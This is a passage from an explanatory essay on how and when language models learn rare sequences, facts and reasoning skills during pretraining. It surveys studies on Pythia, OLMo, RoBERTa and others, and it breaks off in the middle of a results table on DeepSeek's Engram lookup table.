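LeBrun and colleagues also found where the missing probability went. They garbled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens up to 30 times. The model gave these garbled sentences far too much probability, but it did not overestimate the probability of the most likely sentences. In this setting, refining the tail would mean moving probability from nonsense to sensible but unusual sentences.

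An artificial language with a known grammar would allow the same comparison word by word. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived a grammar of about 2.5 million rules from half a million sentences in books. They used it to generate 97 million tokens of training text and calculate the exact probability of each next word. The predictions of a small GPT-2 model correlated strongly with the true probabilities, and different classes of words had very different learning curves. But a correlation doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are right, and the grammar produces only single sentences, so the experiment doesn't test the use of distant context.

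For real English, researchers can compare a model's predictions with people's guesses. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. On average, Pythia-2.8B's probabilities roughly matched the share of people who gave a word when that share was 1% or 100%, but were much too low in between. Words that three-quarters of people chose got a probability of only about 0.25.

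On this test, the biggest errors are in the middle of the range, not the tail. But people asked for one word tend to give the most obvious one, which writers often don't use, so even a model that predicts written text perfectly could fall short of these figures. And with about 100 answers per sentence, the test can't measure anything much rarer than 1%. Jacobs and Grobol also found that longer training brought the models' rankings closer to people's, but the gains shrank over time and the match got slightly worse at the end.

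An indirect test reaches further into the tail. If a model gives slightly too much probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, it will eventually pick one while generating text, which makes its next predictions less certain. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this effect by comparing a model's average uncertainty while generating text with its average surprisal on human text, which should be equal. In models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights, the uncertainty was too high and grew as the text got longer.

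Larger models were only slightly better. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the error fell roughly as the model's size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had about 11% less error. On computer code the exponent was about −0.3, which halves the error for the same increase. Cao and colleagues relate this difference to the tail of rare sequences. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1/k^α, then the share of text made up of words that a model has seen exactly once shrinks with the number of training words m as:

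share seen once ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and new rare words keep appearing almost as fast as the model learns the old ones. In the study's code data α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The match with the measured values is encouraging, but it comes from only three collections of text. The study also compared finished models, so it shows that the tail improves slowly with scale but doesn't show when it improves during training.

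A result from Michaud and colleagues suggests that unlikely tokens account for much of the remaining loss. In the Pythia models, surprisals near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with surprisals of about 5 to 10 bits, which means the models had given them probabilities between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. We can't tell how much of this loss further training could remove, because many of these tokens may be unpredictable even for a perfect model.

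### Rarity or distance?

Alongside the trend by frequency, the 2026 token study found the trend by distance, with later learning times for tokens that need a longer context, even past 256 tokens. Rarity and distance predict different things for some tokens:

| | The last few tokens are enough | Distant context is needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Common token** | *of* after "in front" | *lane* in the fastlane advertisement |
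| **Rare token** | "inity" after "educated at Tr" | an unusual surname last mentioned three paragraphs earlier |

The model should learn the bottom row last if rarity determines what it learns late, and the right-hand column last if distance does. The researchers compared the rows and the columns separately but didn't report results for the four combinations. Rare names often refer back to something earlier in a document, so rarity could partly explain the distance trend, or distance the rarity trend.

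The 90% threshold used to define how much context a token needs may also distort the trend by distance. If the model predicts a token badly even with the full context, almost any context can recover 90% of that poor performance, so the token may count as needing very little. Many such tokens in the GPT-2 runs reached their lowest surprisal within the first thousand steps. If the same happened here, they would make the short-context group seem to be learned earlier than it was.

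The arithmetic experiment offers some evidence that the frequency of a *type* of problem doesn't determine the order of learning. In one version, chains of every length from 1 to 10 were equally common in the training data, and the model still learned shorter chains before longer ones. There are many more possible long chains than short ones, though, so each particular long chain was rarer.

The researchers' explanation combines the two ideas. They suppose that language contains patterns at many levels, from common word pairs to elaborate combinations, and that each higher level has more possible patterns, each of which occurs less often. On this account, a model learns to predict a token only once it has learned every pattern the token depends on. It can therefore learn to predict a common word late if the word depends on a rare pattern, and patterns that span hundreds of tokens would often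 be among the rarest. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how often such patterns occur in real text. The formula for the prediction horizon rests on a similar idea, that a weak correlation between distant words takes more text to detect.

Unlikely continuations fit the result on distance better than the other sense of "tail", rare words. If predicting a token takes more than 256 tokens of context, then almost by definition the last four tokens predict it less well than the whole passage does. But other unlikely continuations stay unlikely however much of the passage the model uses, and the model has little to learn about them beyond their rough frequency. "Longer context" therefore describes the late improvement more precisely than "the tail" does, at least for common words. For rare words, frequency probably has a separate effect.

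Neither description has passed the most direct test, measuring how much each group of tokens contributes to the later fall in loss. Average learning times don't show this, because a group learned late may be too small, or improve too little, to contribute much. The Xiaohongshu researchers have published the loss curves of a million tokens, so others could now combine the size and timing of each token's improvement with its frequency and the context it needs.

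## When facts about the world are learned

Most facts appear rarely in text, so they are an obvious place to look for a tail that models learn late. Chang, Tu and Bergen rely on *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) for this part of their claim.

### A model that fills in blanks

The model in that study was RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Liu and colleagues trained a version with 125 million weights on 46 billion tokens of books, news, web pages and other text. They made almost three passes through the text and tested about 62 checkpoints. In the tests of facts, they hid one word of a sentence, such as *symbols* in "A Turing machine handles symbols on a strip of tape". The model passed if it gave the hidden word a higher probability than any other word.

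RoBERTa learned grammar first, making 97% of its overall improvement on one set of grammar tests within the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score, and on many of the reasoning tests it hardly improved at all.

The training text also affected how well models learned facts. When the researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of Wikipedia, news and stories, scores for facts varied more between the models than any other scores, and they rose very slowly with training on stories. Many of the questions came from Wikipedia, so the likely reason is that stories seldom mention the facts tested.

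This is weak support for the 2024 claim. RoBERTa sees the words on both sides of a gap, so its task differs from an n-gram model's, and the researchers didn't compare the two. The timing is also hard to relate to an n-gram phase. A fifth of the run is about 25 billion tokens, whereas Pythia's loss on bigram text had stopped rising by about 2 billion. The "early" grammar and the "late" facts could both have reached their 97% marks long after an n-gram phase.

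### Is a fact a tail n-gram?

Whether a counting model can supply a fact depends on the wording. The table shows what a 5-gram model could do with the capital of Japan:

| Text so far | Last four words | What a 5-gram model can do |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is | capital of Japan is | Predict *Tokyo* from counts |
| The capital of Japan is the city of | is the city of | Make the same prediction for every country |
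| Japan's government sits in | Japan's government sits in | Predict *Tokyo* only if the corpus contains this wording |
| Tokyo is the capital of | is the capital of | Make the same prediction for every city |
| Is Japan's capital (a) Osaka or (b) Tokyo? The correct answer is | The correct answer is | Make the same prediction for every question |

The first wording is a common phrase and *Tokyo* is a very likely next word, so it isn't in the tail and a network could get it right during the n-gram phase. In the second, *Tokyo* is an unlikely continuation of the last four words, and the third wording is a rare sequence. A longer n-gram would reach back to *Japan* in the second wording, but it would help only if the corpus contained the same sentence. To get all five wordings right, a network needs a link between Japan and Tokyo that doesn't depend on particular words.

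*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) followed the second wording through 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M. The probability of *Tokyo* stayed near zero until about step 1,000, when the bigram stage was over. *Tokyo* first became the model's top choice at step 8,000, after about 17 billion tokens. Between steps 12,000 and 56,000, the model mostly ranked common words such as *the* higher, and *Tokyo* finished with a probability of only 8%. In the same test for France, only the largest of three small models learned *Paris*, and the probability it gave the word later declined.

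These are a few prompts from the demonstration of a software tool, so they can't establish a general rule. But they show a famous fact being learned well after the n-gram phase, on a prompt whose wording short n-grams can't complete.

### Invented people and a long plateau

It is hard to know which wordings of a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, therefore trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers had 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

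A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn that one of 800 cities comes after *is a native of*. If it divides its probability evenly among them, the surprisal of the right city is log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits, and for the 200 universities it is 7.6 bits. Zucchet and colleagues call the average surprisal over all the attributes the no-knowledge baseline. It is also about the best that short n-grams can do when the name is too far back for them to include.

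The model reached this baseline very quickly, and then its loss stopped falling. After a long plateau, it progressively learned to connect people with their own attributes. The same three stages appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a network that used a running memory instead of attention. Zucchet and colleagues compare the change during the plateau to the step from bigrams to trigrams, but with concepts instead of neighbouring tokens. The model first learns which values go with *birthplace*, and later which value goes with the combination of *birthplace* and a particular person.

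Earlier research on trained models suggests which components have to form during the plateau. Attention heads in the first layer gather the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then look up what the network has stored about that person, and a later attention layer retrieves the relevant attribute. Until that later layer can do this, the error signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over all the words in the sentence instead of concentrating on the name, so the network hardly learns whose birthplace it was. The lookup and the later attention layer are each of little use without the other, as in the example of *ate the* and *read the*.

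The researchers tested this by training a new model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those an older model produced on the same text. The new model learned faster the further the older one had got through the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau it had no plateau at all. This took no extra biographies, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole reason for the delay. However, the older model had trained on the same people, and its attention patterns might have carried some information about them.

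Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. The model was probably then attending to the words that identify the attribute rather than the name. What it had learned about overall frequencies therefore hindered it from learning facts for a while.

The number of examples still matters. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, since each person then appeared less often. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because the network could build its recall mechanism from the frequent people and then use it for everyone. But the network then took longer to learn about the rare people.

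Once the model could recall facts about people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. During the plateau, its predictions for these unseen people had followed the overall frequencies, which is the best any model could do. After the plateau, its loss on them rose, much as Pythia's loss on bigram text rises when the network moves beyond bigrams.

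"Gradual refinement of rare sequences" is a reasonable description of the last stage of this experiment, but it leaves out the plateau, when the network built the mechanism that made the refinement possible. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar plateaus occur when models train on ordinary text, where the average loss could hide them, but didn't test this.

### Invented facts in a real training run

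Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to the training of much larger models. They used OLMo, a family of models whose checkpoints and training text are public. They took models with 1 and 7 billion weights and resumed training from three points, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. The researchers inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. The repeats used either the same words or a paraphrase.

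After each exposure, the log probability of the invented facts jumped within a few steps. The gain then faded, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure erased about the same share of the original gain.

A simplified calculation shows why this would make a model learn rare facts late. Suppose an answer's surprisal starts at 10 bits, each exposure lowers it by 1 bit, and half of that gain survives until the next exposure. After 18 exposures the surprisal is down to 1 bit, which is a probability of one half. For a fact that is ten times rarer, more of each gain fades between exposures. If only a quarter survives, the model needs 36 exposures at intervals ten times as long, so it takes twenty times as long to learn the fact. If nothing survives, it never learns the fact. Chang, Park and colleagues propose that there is a limit to how rare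 a fact can be and still be learned, which they call the learnability threshold, although they inferred it from the rate of forgetting rather than observing it directly.

Seeing a new fact once had about the same immediate effect after 1.5 trillion tokens of training as after 170 billion. The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but extra training didn't make either model learn new facts faster. So over this part of training, models seem to learn facts late because the exposures take a long time to add up. This is probably the best evidence that learning facts is a gradual refinement of rare sequences.

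This result doesn't conflict with the plateau in the synthetic biographies, because even the earliest of the three starting points is far beyond the n-gram phase, and any general recall mechanism should have formed by then. The exception was the smaller model's earliest checkpoint, where learning was much less stable. Chang, Park and colleagues therefore suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts reliably, and that small models may need more.

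The model also improved on wordings that were not in the training text, whereas a table of counts would improve only on wordings it had stored. The model improved most on the exact training sentences, less on paraphrases, and least on questions that combined several sentences of a passage. When it had trained on paraphrased passages, the difference between the original sentences and new paraphrases almost disappeared.

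### One fact in six formats

A model that improves on paraphrases of a fact may still be unable to use the fact in every format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on 230 facts at 105 checkpoints, 100 of which were from pre-training. The facts covered five kinds of information, including capitals, official languages and the instruments that musicians play. For each fact, the model had to complete a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose the right answer from a list, pick out a wrong one, and judge whether a statement was true. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each format and counted a fact as known if the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6.

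If a network kept each fact in one place, a model that can name the capital of France when asked an open question should also choose *Paris* from a list, as long as it can handle multiple-choice questions in general. Elhelo and colleagues found 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test this. In 47.9% of them, the model did not give the fact correctly in the second format by the expected checkpoint. In a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%, or 33.5% with a stricter threshold for knowing a fact.

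Some of these failures may reflect weakness with the format itself, because the researchers treated a model as able to handle a format once it knew only a quarter of the facts in that format. But after they adjusted for the average difficulty of each fact and each format, particular combinations of the two still accounted for 23% of the variation in the final 7-billion-weight model.

Elhelo and colleagues searched other fully trained models for small sets of neurons and attention heads necessary for recalling one fact in one format. In OLMo 2, removing such a set for official languages lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. As with Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks, the search may exaggerate how separate these parts are.

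The order of the formats also mattered. Facts that a model had learned to produce in its own words generally carried over to the other formats, but facts that it could only recognize often didn't. A model therefore doesn't learn that Tokyo is the capital of Japan at a single moment. It might complete the stock phrase during the n-gram phase and still fail a multiple-choice question long afterwards, so a study that tested only the phrase would date the learning much earlier than one that used only multiple-choice questions.

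### Smooth loss and unsteady answers

Even when tested in one format, a model can gain a fact and later lose it. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five Romanian models, with 160 million to 6 billion weights, on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. Rotaru tested them on 1,000 questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, counting the answer with the highest average log probability per token, out of four, as the model's choice.

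All five models learned basic grammar early. In a test with 100 pairs of phrases, even the smallest model soon gave the correct phrase a clearly higher probability than the incorrect one. Quiz scores also rose above the 25% chance level, but then fluctuated by several percentage points between checkpoints, while the loss on held-out text fell smoothly.

The score often changed only a little when many more answers had switched between right and wrong. If a model newly gets 60 questions right and 50 others wrong, its score rises by one point although 110 answers have changed. Rotaru found that tens of answers, and sometimes more than a hundred, switched between neighbouring checkpoints.

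Rotaru warns against reading this as forgetting. When the right answer and its closest rival have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny shift can swap them. This explanation also fits the drop in changes near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling and each step altered the weights less. The probabilities could therefore be improving gradually, as the 2024 description suggests, even while the quiz score fluctuates.

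Loss and recall can also diverge more sharply. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a finished Llama model with a billion weights that was then trained on the same documents 100 times. Its perplexity fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. So much repetition is unusual in pre-training, but the result is a reason to be wary of using loss to judge when a model learns facts.

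### Frequency as a rival explanation

Models might learn facts late simply because facts are rare, just as they learn rare words late under Zipf's law. If so, a model would learn famous facts early and obscure ones late, and it would learn rare phrases that state no fact just as slowly. World knowledge would then not be a separate, subtler ability that arrives late in training. Comparing facts with equally rare phrases of that kind would be the clearest test, but these studies looked only at facts.

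How often a fact appears in the training data explains much of whether a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Yihong Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. At the end of training, the logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The model knew about 80% of the English facts after 209 billion tokens, an eighth of the way through the run, and improved very little on them after that.

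The correlation between frequency and recall was weak after 20 and 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 by about 125 billion. If only exposure mattered, frequency should predict recall from the start, because the model would learn the most frequent facts first. One possible explanation for the delay is that the network had to build a recall mechanism before it could benefit from exposure. A more mundane one is that the model knew too few facts at first for any pattern to show.

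The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a language such as Catalan, mainly when they were frequent in English. This happened for only a few kinds of fact, mostly those involving names, which often have the same spelling in both languages. Still, an English sentence can help with a question in Catalan only if the network has learned something more general than the sentence.

Frequency matters in other designs too. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained two transformers, a network with a running memory and a Mamba model, each in two sizes, on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that contain both halves of it. The finished models chose the right answer for 79 to 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, but for only 26 to 33% of the rest. The larger models did better on the rarer facts,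 but size made no consistent difference on the common ones.

Model size mattered even more in the Romanian quiz. The smallest model finished at 35.9% and the largest at 65.0%, although both had read the same text. The smallest stayed between 34 and 38% from early in training, so further exposures helped it little. Its limited capacity, and not only the rarity of the facts, must have kept it from learning more.

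A raw count also treats all mentions of a fact as equal. *LMEnt* (2025) describes models trained on Wikipedia with an index of every passage that mentions a person, place or other entity, even by a pronoun. A model with a billion weights again did better on frequent facts overall. But between two checkpoints, it learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in no more than ten passages and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared in more than a thousand. Among the very frequent facts, those the model got right were more likely to have passages that named both the subject and the answer. A model probably learns less about Buffalo from a sentence about "his hometown" than from one that names the city.

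Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried to get around such counts altogether. They used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024, and measured how much the surprisal of a question and its answer varied among them:

temporal variability = standard deviation over the eight years / average over the eight years

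The score should be low for knowledge that text from every year covers about equally. The researchers calculated it for 16,239 multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and common sense. They then followed the most and least variable thirds of the questions through the training of six other models.

At the earliest checkpoints, the two groups of questions were about equally hard. By the end, the models did better on the variable questions in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 percentage points after an adjustment for guessing. This looks like late learning of knowledge that is unevenly spread through the text. But the gap shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for the questions' average surprisal, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well the eight yearly models answered them. The gap held up best on the science and general-knowledge tests.

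Temporal variability also differs from rarity. In the other studies, models finished with lower scores on rare facts, but here they finished with higher scores on the variable questions. Those questions include everyday matters, such as how to tell when a cake is done, which may be common in every year's text but come up in different ways. The late improvement is therefore evidence that models learn some knowledge later than other knowledge of similar difficulty, but it doesn't show that the later knowledge is in the tail.

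## When reasoning skills are learned: 91 tasks across four model families

Skills are harder to count in a training text than facts are. Adding two fractions isn't tied to particular words, and a model that has learned to do it can add fractions that never appear in its training text. Chang, Tu and Bergen nevertheless place both reasoning and world knowledge late in training. The RoBERTa study they rely on provides little evidence about when reasoning is learned, because the model hardly improved on many of the reasoning tests.

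In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much easier tests. They tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia, and LLM360 (Amber and Crystal).

### Simple tasks and chains of them

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composites, which chain simple operations together:

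| Kind of task | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Word form | run | running |
| Logic | Fact A is true. Fact B is true. Is "A and B" true? | True |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
| Composite: word form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: translation, then capitals | hello | BONJOUR |

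Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in their main comparison. An answer had to match exactly to be correct. They used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training (300 billion for Pythia), and reported that these were roughly 20 billion tokens apart.

The models learned to copy first. Next they learned simple operations on letters, such as changing a word to capitals, along with finding a fact in a short passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned logic, followed by simple world knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning.

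Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The researchers measured this similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, although Amber's training text was mostly natural language and Crystal's leaned towards code.

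These results can't show whether the n-gram phase must end before a model can learn a skill. Pythia's bigram stage and the formation of induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models both ended within 5 billion tokens, so checkpoints taken every 20 billion tokens miss them. Earlier checkpoints might not have helped much. The tasks rely on in-context learning, so a model that had stored *Kabul* as a likely word after "the capital of Afghanistan is" could still fail when the prompt gave only the country's name. It is also unsurprising that copying comes first, since no model can pass the test without using its context.

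The order suggests that models don't learn "world knowledge and reasoning" all at once, late in training. They pass some reasoning tests before they can name most capitals, and others long afterwards. But exactly where logic and knowledge fall in the order depends on the details of the tests. Each of the three simplest logic tasks has only 12 questions, with two possible answers. A model that guesses gets at least 10 right about 2% of the time, and with 20 checkpoints it has up to 20 chances to do so. The test of capitals covers 184 countries, and a model needs 148 correct answers to pass the threshold. It could learn *Paris* and *Tokyo* early and still fail until it had learned the capitals of many small countries. World knowledge comes late here partly because the test requires rarer facts, which fits the idea of a tail of rare sequences quite well.

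### Later, or only harder?

A fixed threshold also mixes up when a model learns a task with how well it ever does the task. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises at the same pace, covering half of the remaining distance to its final level every 100 billion tokens:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 100% | 82% |
| Reaches half its final accuracy | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
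| Reaches 80% of its final accuracy | 232 billion tokens | 232 billion tokens |
| Reaches an accuracy of 80% | 232 billion tokens | 536 billion tokens |

The model reaches the fixed threshold much later on task B, but it reaches the same fraction of its final performance on both tasks at the same time.

Liu and colleagues tried fixed and relative thresholds on nine of the models. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the average correlation between models was 0.86. When models had to reach 80% at three checkpoints in a row, it was 0.79, so lucky guesses can't account for much of the agreement. With thresholds relative to each model's best score, the average fell to 0.53 at half of that score and 0.50 at 80% of it. Between Pythia-1.4B and the largest OLMo-2 model, the correlation at 80% of the best score was only 0.08.

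The researchers blame the relative measure. If a weak model's best score on three-step arithmetic is 10%, it reaches half of that at 5%, perhaps at its first checkpoint, without having learned any arithmetic. They argue that a fixed threshold captures when a model can actually do the computation, and that different models gain these abilities in the same order.

That is a fair defence, but the fixed threshold is also biased. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place in its ranking, so when two models fail the same tasks, this counts as agreement about when those tasks are learned. The 0.81 is good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, which therefore become reliable at them late. It is weaker evidence of when the models start to improve, which a description of "early" and "late" learning also needs to include.

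### Does one skill wait for another?

The composite tasks test a different explanation for late learning. A model may learn to turn *run* into *RUNNING* late because it must first be able to form *running* and write in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than either component. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in 3 cases before both. If the order were random, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so 54 out of 76 is well above chance.

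However, the composites would usually come last even if no skill helped the model to learn another. Suppose a model translates 90% of words correctly and capitalizes 85% correctly, and the errors are unrelated. It will get both steps right only about 77% of the time, so it has passed 80% on both components but not yet on the composite. Also, 14 of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on these throughout training. If a model never learns a composite, it can't learn it before the components, so any such cases among the 54 followed the predicted order automatically.

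The three cases in which the composite beat both components all involved taking a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the model gets a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", but in the composites it gets a single word, so the composites may just have been easier.

For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged the network's internal state over the prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. They could predict a composite task's curve from the curves of the other tasks, weighted by similarity, and the predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. Composites therefore seem to share something that their components lack, possibly the ability to combine steps.

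Dependence is still hard to separate from rarity, because a combination of two operations is nearly always rarer in text than either operation alone. A cleaner comparison would hold frequency constant. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) comes close by testing both the form and the meaning of the same rare phrases, including *let alone* and *much less*.

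For the form, they checked whether models disfavour sentences like "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one", which would be grammatical with *or*. For the meaning, they used pairs such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one". Any model that knows something about rocks will prefer *easier* to *harder* in the second sentence, so the test measures how much *let alone* strengthens the preference. A model passes an item if

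surprisal(*harder* version) − surprisal(*easier* version)

is larger after *let alone* than after *or*. In other items the researchers swapped the two rocks, so that the phrase implies something false about the world and the model has to follow the phrase against common sense.

Models learned the form of *let alone* early, at about the same time as general grammar. They learned its meaning much later, as their scores on tests of world knowledge improved. Until then, models, especially the weaker ones, tended to follow common sense regardless of what the phrase implied. The phrase's frequency can't explain this gap, since it is the same in both tests. *Let alone* occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, so a Pythia model has seen it nearly 6,000 times in its first 2 billion tokens. The model may fail on meaning at that point because it doesn't yet know how large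 and small things compare. But the evidence for this is a correlation between learning curves, and passages that reveal what the phrase means may be much rarer than the phrase itself.

### School mathematics

Arithmetic offers a finer scale of difficulty. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024) tested 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, a school curriculum that most American states use. A program generated each problem in symbols and calculated the answer, and GPT-4 turned the symbols into a short story about, say, a pirate ship. GPT-4 then translated the story back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer had changed. The remaining 4,900 problems were new, so the models could not have memorized them.

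Mishra and colleagues tested checkpoints of Amber, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia-12B, including worked solutions to other problems in the prompt. On average, the models learned the skills of the early grades first, although nobody had arranged the training text by grade. OLMo-2's pre-training ended with a separate stage rich in mathematics and science, so some of its late gains may come from the change in text. The researchers suggest that easier skills come first because people's written reasoning builds on them.

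The exceptions are more informative than the general trend. Pupils don't learn whole-number exponents until sixth grade, but the models learned them very quickly, probably because there are few small powers to remember. Bases from 2 to 10 with exponents from 2 to 4 give only 27. A model can memorize "2 to the power of 5 is 32" as a phrase, like the square root of 4 in Jurafsky and Martin's example.

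The models also learned decimal arithmetic earlier than fraction arithmetic, and some hardly learned fractions at all. Rarity doesn't easily explain this. There are 9,801 ways to add two decimals between 0.01 and 0.99, and 6,561 ways to add two fractions with numerators and denominators from 1 to 9, so a given decimal sum might be at least as rare as a given fraction sum, though we don't know how often either appears in the training text. Mishra and colleagues point out that 0.28 + 0.45 closely resembles 28 + 45, so a model that can add whole numbers already has most of the skills required. To add 7/3 and 2/5, it must first find a common denominator. They also mention that tokenizers may split decimals more like whole numbers, which could be another explanation.

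All the skills improved smoothly. This supports the view that learning is gradual, but only on average, as with the loss, because each skill's score combines many problems.

To check that the models weren't relying on surface patterns, the researchers asked follow-up questions that changed a number in a problem or added a condition. Accuracy on the follow-ups rose along with accuracy on the original problems, but the gap between them widened. The researchers think it widened because the problems a model learns to solve late in training are harder and have harder follow-ups. The models therefore probably gained, in large part, a procedure they could use on altered problems rather than a store of answers, and "refining n-gram probabilities" is a poor description of learning a procedure.

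### Tracking who eats what

Frequencies in the training text don't help with some questions. Suppose a model is given the passage "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and asked what Bob eats. It has to find the right sentence in the passage, because the names and foods could be anything.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) studied how models find the right fact by measuring how their internal state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. If the network finds the fact by name, the change should stay the same when the two sentences trade places. If it finds the fact by position, as "the second one mentioned", the change should reverse direction. Zhou compared the changes before and after the swap using their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine was clearly negative for finished models from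 several families, so they find facts by order of mention.

Zhou then ran the test on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The accuracy in this table comes from a version with four people, in which guessing among the stated foods gives 25%:

| Tokens read | Right answers | Cosine when the sentences trade places |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1% | 0.98 |
| 17 billion | 25% | 0.25 |
| 42 billion | 50% | −0.61 |
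| 210 billion | 67% | −0.74 |
| 839 billion | 86% | −0.56 |
| 3.9 trillion | 89% | −0.59 |
| Finished model | 92% | −0.78 |

The network therefore switched from names to order of mention between 5 and 42 billion tokens, when it still got half the answers wrong. Its accuracy kept rising for trillions of tokens afterwards. At 5 billion tokens it almost never named any of the foods in the passage, so the cosine of 0.98 may mean only that its state still reflected the name it had just read.

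Zhou showed that the network uses this information by intervening on its state. Zhou measured how the state changed between "first fact" and "second fact" (and likewise for other positions), averaged that change over some passages, and added it to the state on new ones. At 210 billion tokens, this made the model answer with the newly indicated fact in 50% of cases, versus 9% for random changes of the same kind. The intervention worked less often at later checkpoints, apparently because the process had moved to other layers while Zhou kept intervening at the same one.

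*Pear* belongs to the "tail" in the sense that it is an unlikely continuation of the last few words of the question, and only the earlier passage makes it likely. The network improves by learning a procedure for finding the right fact in that passage. Rare sequences, the other sense of "tail", can't explain the improvement, because the test uses new names and foods throughout. The passages are also only a few sentences long, so the network didn't need to look further back. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and from sentences built on fixed patterns.

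### An n-gram table inside the model

A network might reason better if it didn't also have to learn n-grams. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by building an n-gram lookup table, called Engram, into a large model.

At two of the network's layers, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in a large table, which returns lists of numbers for each sequence. These numbers are weights that the network learns during training, not counts. A gate compares them with the network's current state, which reflects the wider context, and scales them down if the two don't fit. Engram then adds the result to the state. In examples that the researchers plotted, the gate opened most at the end of set phrases and names, such as "By the way" and "Alexander the Great".

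For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary model. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The researchers cut the selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 in the other model to make room for its table of 5.7 billion weights. Both models had 26.7 billion weights in total, used 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

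| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
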